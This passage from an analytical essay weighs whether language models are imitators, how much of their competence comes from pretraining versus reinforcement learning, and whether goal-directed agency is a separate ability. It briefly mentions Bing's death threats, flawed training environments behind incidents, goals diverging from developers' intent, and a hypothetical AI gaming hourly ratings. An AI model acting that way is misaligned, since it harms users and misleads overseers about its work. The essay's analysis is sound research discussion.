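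Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking by reasoning for itself, and so arriving at a person's next words, or by producing the words a person would use to think the problem through. To test this, he suggested asking a model for the outcome of a news story, then asking it to predict how a person would reason step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, the model owes part of its ability to copying steps of human thought. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, but thought copying human steps would be more useful for most valuable work. The later success of models that write out their reasoning fits his guess, although reinforcement learning now shapes that reasoning too. Forecasting remains a fair test of Yudkowsky's own example. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that by May 2026 general-purpose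 models were approaching the combined forecast of the users of Metaculus, a prediction site, but were still far from the level of its professional forecasters.

Another commenter, titotal, said that a model trained only on human chess games would learn what the champion Magnus Carlsen would play, and would lose badly to an engine built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level after the words "White wins". This is possible in principle, but White often wins human games because Black blunders, and a good predictor would expect the blunder too, so the words "White wins" don't by themselves imply moves better than any human's.

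### Predictors, imitators and simulators

Yudkowsky ends by saying that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators. The term "simulator" comes from janus, a pseudonymous writer who in 2022 compared a language model to the laws of physics. The laws determine what happens next in any situation but have no goals, although some of the animals that obey them do. Similarly, a model determines how a text continues, and the characters in the text may have goals. It will write the villain as readily as the detective, and either character can disappear when the scene ends. During pretraining, each prediction is scored against the next token, regardless of what effect the model's own text would have on the world. Janus saw no reason for such training to give the model goals of its own.

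This supports the detour view's claim that a pretrained model is not itself a goal-directed agent, but it doesn't support a ceiling on the model's ability. Janus rejected the idea that a model can be no more capable than its demonstrators, arguing that it learns general rules from many examples and can apply them to situations the examples don't include.

Yudkowsky disliked the term because it suggests a mind that can easily become any human and only has to work out which one. He thought the harder part was working out who is speaking and what they will say. A person predicts how a flint handaxe will chip without becoming a handaxe. Christiano agreed that models probably don't first choose a person and then simulate them, but still thought much of their ability could come from copying human thought processes.

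Some of this dispute is about words. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that people use "GPT" for two things, and that "simulator" is right for one of them. The trained network on its own is a predictor, since it takes a text and returns probabilities for the next token. When software picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, the system simulates a continuation. If a person would have written the same continuation, the system also imitates that person.

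### Byrnes on observation becoming behaviour

Byrnes calls language models imitators because of this last step, from prediction to output. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When the next letter in a training text is "a", the weight adjustment that makes the model predict "a" also makes it more likely to output "a" in that context. He argues that nothing in a human brain works like this. People's brains learn to predict sights and sounds when they watch someone else, but to act, they have to send commands to their own muscles, and there is no simple way to translate the predictions into those commands.

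People imitate each other, but Byrnes says they do it because they want to. They are more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want some. A pretrained model imitates without needing such a motive, so if it produces a clever step in a plan, Byrnes thinks this is almost always because a human would have written that step in similar circumstances.

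He concedes that "similar" allows for the model to generalise in ways no human would, and mentions the death threats that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made. He also notes that much of the training text is fiction or raw data, which isn't a record of how people behave.

Byrnes and Yudkowsky can both be right, because superhuman prediction doesn't automatically produce superhuman behaviour. Suppose a model has learned more about ammonia than any doctor, and someone asks it to continue a mediocre doctor's diagnosis. The most probable continuation is a mediocre diagnosis, and further pretraining would only make the imitation more accurate. The extra knowledge shows when the next words depend on the patient rather than the doctor, as in a laboratory result. This seems the best defence of premise 1. But it covers only pretraining, and post-training might teach the model to use that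 knowledge differently. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that by 2024 the question of what a pure text predictor could do had become academic, because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

### Whether the inside of the model is human-like

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that "next-token predictor" describes how a system was trained, not how it thinks. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people don't do arithmetic by thinking about either. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns during a person's lifetime by predicting what the senses will deliver next, yet someone adding up numbers doesn't feel that they are predicting anything. Alexander thinks the same goes for language models, and cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break.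 Claude represents the position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such shapes. It uses this geometry to predict the next token, rather than looking up which token usually follows another.

The argument is a good reply to people who say a next-token predictor can't really be thinking. It is a weaker reply to Byrnes, who agrees that brains learn by prediction and says the difference lies in what happens to the predictions afterwards. The neuroscience is also less settled than Alexander suggests. Some researchers found they could predict a listener's brain activity before a word was spoken, and took this as direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. According to eLife's *Language Models* (2026), Schönmann and colleagues reanalysed the data and could explain it without predictive coding. This weakens one piece of evidence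 for predictive coding but doesn't refute the theory.

Reading speed gives a more direct comparison between models and people. People slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers can check whether a model gives the same words low probability, measured by −log p, the same quantity as in the loss. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that in early studies, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. But in studies from about 2022 onwards, with much stronger models, better prediction went with a worse match.

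They attribute the difference to the models' memory. A child encounters at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a word many readers would not expect. Models also keep every earlier word available. Readers stumble badly over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, but the models' probabilities imply only mild difficulty.

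There is also some evidence that models resemble human readers. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) finds that how deep in the network a model settles on a word helps predict how long people take to read it. In any case, reading times mostly measure word-by-word expectations. A model could have quite inhuman expectations about the next word and still, as Christiano suspected, solve a hard problem by following steps it had learned from people.

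### Which of the claims the detour argument needs

The detour argument depends on the training signal being imitation and on that signal being the main source of the models' abilities. The loss formula supports the first claim, except for text that records facts the writer didn't have to work out. The argument also depends on the models' abilities no longer improving once they are a little past the human level. Yudkowsky's post shows that this doesn't follow from the origin of the training text, so it has to come from premise 2, which needs its own evidence.

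The detour argument does not depend on language models thinking like humans, and would be weaker if they did so in every respect. People go beyond the examples they learned from, and have built sciences that way. A model that had learned all the ways of thinking behind human writing would have learned to do this too. Defenders of the detour view therefore have to say that pretraining copies the products of human thought, and perhaps many of its steps, but misses whatever lets people keep adding to what they know.

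## How much competence comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning

Byrnes calls language models imitators because of how pretraining works, but the models people use also go through post-training. Premise 1 therefore holds only if post-training adds little competence. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes 99% of a model's skilful behaviour to imitation and 1% to post-training.

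### Byrnes's estimate in bits

Byrnes supports the figure with a "somewhat-made-up" example in which someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. He guesses that the network would produce a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He compares the stages by their "bits of optimization". One bit is a doubling of the chance of success, so a stage that raises the chance from p to q adds log₂(q/p) bits.

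| Stage of training | Chance of success afterwards | Bits added | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning from ratings | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

His own numbers therefore give pretraining 95% of the credit rather than 99%, which is still nearly all of it.

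The count does show that pretraining is indispensable. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and at odds of 10⁻⁵⁰ there would never be one. (AlphaZero could start from random play because even a randomly played game has a winner.) But most of the 156 bits account for spelling, grammar and notation, which separate a proof from random characters. By the same count, a mathematician gets nearly all her competence from learning to read and write, since random scribbling would practically never produce a proof, but that doesn't mean her university education added little.

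The measure also gives very little credit for reliability, which matters a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only log₂(0.99/0.90), or 0.14 bits, per step, but it raises the chance of completing the task from about 0.003% to 37%. If each step is a choice among 50,000 tokens, going from random choices to a success rate of 0.90 adds about 15.5 bits per step, or more than 1,500 in total, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 14 in total. The training that produced the second improvement would therefore get less than 1% of the credit, even though the system would almost always fail the task without it.

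In the detour argument, premise 1 is meant to suggest that language models will stay close to human examples. Byrnes may be right that most of the bits come from pretraining, but reinforcement learning could still take the models further from those examples, even if it adds few bits.

Byrnes also argues that post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Training on ratings uses little computation, and developers sometimes penalise the model for drifting from its pretrained state. Training on checkable tasks uses more, but mostly to generate attempts. In his 2026 conversation with Liron Shapira, he said that one therefore can't simply compare the computation spent on the two stages. If a model gives the true next token a probability of 1%, seeing that token provides 6.6 bits of information, and pretraining provides some information at every token. A pass-or-fail result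 provides at most one bit about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long.

This is a good reason not to treat the share of computation as the share of competence. Developers also rarely publish how much computation each stage used. DeepSeek's figures for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, imply that the extra training took roughly a twentieth as much processor time as training the base model. In July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that this growth should make Byrnes less certain, and that older studies might not stay relevant for long. Byrnes had already acknowledged that his rule of thumb might fail if reinforcement learning scales up far enough.

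### Solutions the base model could already find

Several experiments compare a model after reinforcement learning with its base model, the version that has only been through pretraining. Many of them use a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At Byrnes's success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the base model has a 63% chance of finding the proof at least once in 1,000 attempts. This probability is called pass@1000, and a model that scores high on it can produce the solution even if most single attempts fail.

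Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, a model's success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, but its pass@256 fell.

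Researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made the base model's good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that it made some problems harder to solve at all. In a small check on two contest problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers high probability, similar to that of the answers it was most likely to write itself.

Byrnes told Shapira that this kind of result implies that reinforcement learning contributes about ten bits, since log₂(1000) is roughly 10. He added that he wasn't sure how much to trust papers from outside the leading companies, which may know better methods.

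Lucky guesses may inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may well hit some by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt contained a valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass a suite of tests.

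A more serious limitation is that pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, even when no one can tell which one. On a task with no automatic check, a person who can't judge the answers themselves can trust a model that usually succeeds, but has little use for one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

The ten-bit figure may not carry over to long tasks either. In the 100-step example, the model with 90% reliability succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. With 200 steps, it would succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts, while the model with 99% reliability would still succeed 13% of the time. The base model could in principle produce every step, but no realistic number of attempts would get it through the whole task. Reinforcement learning that made each step slightly more reliable would then, in practice, give the model a new ability, even if it taught no new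 kind of step.

Yue and colleagues didn't think they had found a permanent limit. They suggested that the training methods of the time explored too little and didn't let the model interact with an environment over many turns. They also left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually beat the base model.

### Getting the gain without the training

If reinforcement learning only makes good answers more frequent, a better way of choosing among the base model's answers should work as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which uses no answer key and doesn't change the model's weights. The software writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then tends to keep whichever version the base model gives the higher probability. After many repetitions, the chance of getting an answer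 is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its original probability, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes about 16 times as likely as that other answer.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. A much simpler change, favouring the more probable token at each step, gave 69.0%. On programming problems, power sampling did better than reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. With Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini, that training lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling raised it to 73.2%. Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

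Byrnes cites this result as support, but it holds up poorly on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer base model, Qwen3-4B. Power sampling recovered less than a fifth of the gain on MATH500. On AIME problems it was no better overall than always taking the most probable token.

| Model and test | Base model | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning | Source |
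|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% | Karan and Du |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% | Karan and Du |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% | Zhang and colleagues |

Reinforcement learning must therefore do something besides favour answers the base model already finds likely. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by running the base version of Qwen3-4B alongside the version trained with reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each answer, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the software used the trained model's token instead. These substitutions made up only about 4% of tokens, but they raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%,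 closing 90.5% of the gap to the trained model's 19.3%.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same produced 35% of the gain. The trained model's later word choices mattered more, but the researchers couldn't reproduce them with a simple rule. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its success rate fell to 4.5%.

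This fits the conclusion of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2025 paper by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues that Byrnes also cites. Venhoff's team steered base models towards particular reasoning steps, such as checking or backtracking, at moments when a reasoning model would take them. On two sets of mathematics problems, this closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models while steering only 12% of tokens.

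The trained model chose about 4 per cent of the tokens in Zhang's experiment, which came to some 250 choices per answer because the combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens. Those choices also changed what the base model wrote next, since its answers were only about half as long when it worked alone. Knowing when to stop and check is arguably a large part of being good at mathematics. The experiments support Byrnes's claim that most of the text comes from patterns learned in pretraining, but they don't show that whatever chooses between those patterns is unimportant.

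In 2025, two projects produced similar gains by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on very few examples. The s1 project used 1,000 worked solutions and LIMO used about 800, and both produced a strong solver of competition problems. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, which suggests that it already knew it. But the model had seen a great deal of mathematics in its earlier training, and many of the solutions came from other AI models that had been through reinforcement learning.

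That makes the small-data results hard to use as evidence for premise 1. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a base model on another model's reasoning, let the base model solve more problems than before at every number of attempts they tested. A distilled model learns by imitation, but it imitates another model, and part of what it copies may have come from that model's trial and error.

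### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something new

The best-known study on the other side is *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than was usual in academic work, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded on some kinds of task where the base model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, which suggests that Yue and colleagues might have seen a different pattern with longer training on less familiar problems.

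*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers taught a model invented rules for transforming strings of text, one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two rules in a row. The model learned to combine rules it had never seen together and could handle longer chains than any in its training. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same kind of problem didn't have this effect. The rules were artificial, but the experiment comes close to isolating what reinforcement learning adds, because the model learned the individual rules by imitation and learned to combine them from reward.

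The 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives weaker evidence of the same kind. With 256 attempts, Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of the AIME problems as a base model and 61.4% after reinforcement learning, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, which was clearly better than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a finite number of attempts can't reveal everything a model can produce. If the lead is real, the trained model had learned useful choices that its own pass@256 didn't show, because it had also become much less varied.

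All of this evidence comes from small models and mostly school-level mathematics. It suggests that brief reinforcement learning on familiar problems mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, while longer training or training on new combinations of skills can add to them.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that allow a comparison among much larger models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "*harnessing*" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposed that companies track this intelligence by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. He wanted companies to use perplexity, along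 with other measurements, to agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives his main numbers. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. On this account a number that takes no notice of reinforcement learning is a good guide to what the finished system will be able to do.

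Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all, so it can't register what that stage adds. He compared OpenAI's losses with an overall capability score that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures:

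| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are ordinary chat models, while o1 and o3 had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 improved the loss by 0.028 and scored 10 points higher, while o3 had almost the same loss and scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as each other, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

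*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That seems right, but some of the difference may have other causes. The reasoning models also generate much more text before giving a final answer, and they may have been fine-tuned on better examples. Pachocki says that written-out reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. If so, perplexity doesn't capture something that plainly helps with hard problems.

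凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two further objections from Kaplan to using perplexity as the basis for a limit. The first is that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The second is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic already has thousands of environments for such training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Only the second objection bears on where competence comes from, because it assumes reinforcement learning could make up for at least some of the missing pretraining.

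The history of the two measures doesn't clearly support either man's view. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss showed no matching change, falling by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. This suggests something other than better prediction drove the faster progress of 2024 and 2025, although OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024.

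From February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. The breakthroughs in mathematics came during this period, which fits Pachocki's account. But the models behind them had presumably also been trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed. The loss was also measured on a single test set, taken from OpenAI's own code.

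### What this implies for premise 1

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki mainly addresses where a model's intelligence comes from, while Kaplan addresses why two models of similar loss can differ so much. Pretraining could supply most of the competence of both GPT-4o and o3 while reinforcement learning supplies most of the difference between them. The figures in Byrnes's example follow the same pattern, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adding only 3% of the bits but making the model 30 times as likely to find the proof.

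If Pachocki is right, premise 1 is largely correct about which stage of training matters most. But he describes that stage as prediction rather than imitation, and he concludes that the pretraining curve is the best available guide to much more powerful AI, while the detour view treats the smooth improvement of language models as a poor guide.

If Kaplan is right, premise 1 is a fair description of GPT-4o but leaves out much of what made o3 better. A growing share of the models' competence would then come from training that rewards results, which is one of the things Byrnes means by consequentialism. That would put language models some way along his "rebuilding" branch, in which developers turn them into a different kind of system by adding to them.

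The studies that give reinforcement learning a minor role support Byrnes's premise 1, because they show that a small intervention can make a base model a much better reasoner. But they also create a problem for premise 4, which says that turning a language model into a goal-directed agent takes a separate and difficult ingredient. If a few hundred well-placed tokens can nearly double a model's success on contest mathematics, it is more plausible that a modest amount of further training could bring out agency too.

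## Goal-directed agency: a thin layer or a separate ability

Premise 4 is that turning a language model into a goal-directed agent takes a separate ability that is hard to build. People who think agency is a thin layer on top of the model disagree. The two sides often mean different things by "agent", so it helps to define the term first.

### Three criteria of agency

Software companies usually call a model an agent if it runs in a loop with tools. AI risk researchers more often mean a system that steers towards an outcome and finds ways round obstacles. Some also require the system to keep the same goals from one task to the next. Four familiar systems meet these criteria to very different degrees.

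| System | Runs in a loop with tools | Steers towards an outcome despite obstacles | Holds goals across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, with a sensor and a switch | Only against changes in temperature | It has only one task |
| Chess engine | Partly; it answers each move | Yes, but only on the board | It has only one task |
| Chatbot playing a character | No | The character may, within the story | The character's goals end with the story |
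| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, across many software problems | Mostly not; each request brings its own goal |

The loop criterion is too easy to meet. A programmer can put any language model in a loop with a short scaffold, so premise 4 would plainly be false under this criterion.

Steering is a matter of degree. A thermostat keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window, but it has no other way to warm the room if someone unplugs the heater. A chess engine can force checkmate against a huge variety of replies, but it can do nothing if its opponent walks away. A coding agent can deal with a failing test, a missing package or a misleading error message, often in a program that is new to it.

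A chatbot is a difficult case because it can play characters that have goals. If a user asks it to play a bank robber, the robber may think of something clever when the guard comes back early. But the guard exists only in the text, and the chatbot can just as easily write that he falls asleep. Like the simulated characters that janus described, the robber disappears when the scene ends, and the usual assistant returns. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes one theory of that assistant, also discussed by Anthropic, in which post-training biases the model towards always simulating one character, such as Claude. In the post's example, a robot run by Claude is making coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character either never thinks of kicking the baby aside or rejects the idea because of the result. On this theory, the user supplies the ends, and the character that persists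 across tasks is mostly a way of choosing between means.

The argument about takeoff speed doesn't depend on persistent goals. An AI that could carry out a year of AI research on request would speed up the field even if it took its goal from a prompt and dropped it afterwards. (Persistent goals matter more for whether people could stay in control of it.) Premise 4 therefore has to be about the ability to steer toward a goal over long periods and past many kinds of obstacle. Byrnes's example of an AI that founds a company and builds it up without human help tests this ability.

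### The case for a thin layer

People write to achieve things, so a model that predicts their writing well has to infer some of what they believe and want. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that language models sometimes make these inferences, and that the inferred beliefs and goals then shape the text they produce, much as a writer's own would.

Andreas illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labels for the authors' types. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state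 to the average for type A articles, it generated type A statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to write coherently as one author at a time, even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent.

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted the rating with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed this neuron at an extreme value, the network wrote glowing or hostile reviews, depending on which extreme they chose.

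If the same holds for goals in general, developers don't have to build a mechanism for pursuing them. They only need a prompt or a little fine-tuning to put the model into the state that corresponds to a capable writer with the right goal. Andreas called this a starting point and reported failures. In one, a version of GPT-3 was given a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and it added that the mother had always made it for them as a child.

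His evidence also comes from short texts. Writing ten statements or a product review takes little persistence, and no document contains everything that someone thought and did while building a company.

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the thin-layer idea on much longer work. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight Chinese model with 355 billion parameters, on just 78 examples of software and research projects. Sixty of the requests came from working developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from changes to popular open-source programs. Four PhD students worked with GPT-5 to complete every request. The training examples are recordings of that work, including the reasoning, commands, errors and repairs. They average about 42,000 tokens, and the longest has 152,000.

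The main test was AgencyBench, which has ten multi-part projects and allows up to three rounds of attempts. The researchers also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three larger datasets that other groups had made.

| Added training for GLM-4.5 | Examples | Average AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| General agent recordings | 260 | 29.2% |
| Web agent recordings | 7,610 | 36.7% |
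| Coding agent recordings | 10,000 | 47.8% |

The 78 examples also doubled the score of a smaller version of the model, from 17.0% to 34.3%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that a model's ability to act on its own depends on a few well-chosen demonstrations, not on the amount of data.

This is weaker support for the thin-layer account than it looks. GLM-4.5's developers had already trained it to use tools, so the 78 examples didn't turn a text predictor into an agent. GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations, and some of what it demonstrated presumably came from its own reinforcement learning. Small sets of worked mathematics solutions have the same problem. The training and test projects may also have been similar. The paper illustrates its requests with a project to build the board game Gomoku, which is also one of the ten test projects.

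The gain mostly disappeared on other tests. The average of seven scores from established coding and tool-use benchmarks rose from 42.1% to 45.6% when the models had the same command-line tools, and the researchers report a rise from 48.7% to 50.0% without them. So the examples seem to have taught GLM-4.5 a way of working on one type of project. A thin layer can evidently make a big difference to a model that is already something of an agent, but this result doesn't show how much effort the earlier layers took.

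### The case for a separate ability

Human text mostly shows finished work. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a company's history leaves out most of the plans that went nowhere. Bug reports, forum threads and the revision histories of open-source programs do include failures, but they rarely show one person's continuous effort over months, with the reason for each change of plan. They also show people recovering from human mistakes, while a model has to recover from its own.

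Byrnes told Liron Shapira that language models are much better at imitating what people do over minutes, or maybe hours, than over days, weeks and months. He thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks supplies some of what is missing, because it can strengthen habits such as noticing that an approach has failed and switching to another. He describes this as "sprinkling a little bit of consequentialism on top", which fits his estimate that pretraining supplies nearly all the bits. Shapira called it a thin layer. On the thin-layer account, a little consequentialism is enough, but Byrnes thinks that adding more than a little would either turn language models into something else or stop them working.

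The best experimental support for a separate ability comes from a toy problem in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. They trained language-model-style networks of several sizes to predict the program's next step, then let each network continue from its own previous steps. Larger networks predicted single steps better. But when the networks continued on their own, increasing their size improved their ability to head for the right place faster than their ability to stay on course, so most of the remaining error was scatter. The researchers suggest that such models learn the objective sooner than "the ability to maintain long coherent action sequences".

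In this example, imitation taught the goal and the persistence at different rates, as the separate-ability case predicts. But persistence improved with size, and the networks had no practice at recovering, since every example showed the program on its proper course and nobody rewarded them for reaching the bottom. LIMI's recordings include repairs, and reinforcement learning gives a model practice at recovering from its own errors. Persistence may be a separate ability that developers already know how to train, in which case premise 4 is wrong to call it hard, even though it is right that the ability is separate.

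### Soares on wanting things

By 2023 many people thought language models had undermined some researchers' prediction that AI would consist of agents, because the models didn't seem to want anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects, and that their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact".

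Soares defined wanting by behaviour, so that an AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. Soares then argued that long tasks require this behaviour, because the world is large and surprising enough to disrupt any plan, and a system that switches to a new target after each setback won't reach its original one.

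The argument doesn't cover which outcomes an AI will want. Soares thought they were very unlikely to be exactly the ones its developers intended. Human evolution is a similar case, since humans evolved under pressure to reproduce but then invented birth control.

A later reviewer on the forum thought the main point was correct but obvious. Language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, which may reassure someone worried about AI risk and disappoint an investor who wants an AI that can run a company. As companies fix this limitation for the investor, they also remove the reason for reassurance.

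Soares's claim that wanting things comes with the ability to do long tasks gave people who expected agents a good defence in 2023. If he was right, language models that did neither were poor evidence about later systems that would do both. But the detour view is harder to defend once language models succeed at long tasks, and by 2026 they often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. If these models want things in the behavioural sense, they are goal-directed agents to that extent, and they developed out of the systems that the detour view sets aside. If they do long tasks without wanting anything, Soares's claim is wrong, and there is less reason to think that takeoff has to wait for a different kind of AI.

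Soares can easily accept the first possibility. He wrote that the gap was a matter of degree and was already closing, and he never claimed that language models could not close it. The possibility is a bigger problem for Byrnes. He can reply that a day's programming is still too short, and that the real test is months or years of work in which each discovery builds on the last. That is a reasonable position, but in taking it he concedes that language models steer over short periods, and the dispute is then about how far this will extend.

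Commenters on the post objected to the definition. A model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways around obstacles to X, but it will do the same for Y if asked about Y, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the goal. Another commenter imagined an AI that works on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how promising it looks. The AI might finish the project while aiming only at good hourly ratings. Both objections show that steering doesn't imply persistent goals, which matters a great deal for safety but less for the speed of takeoff, since the work gets done in both cases.

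### How fully models use their abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure persistence separately from skill. They compared how well a model does with how well it could do if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 by doing as well as its poor measurements allow.

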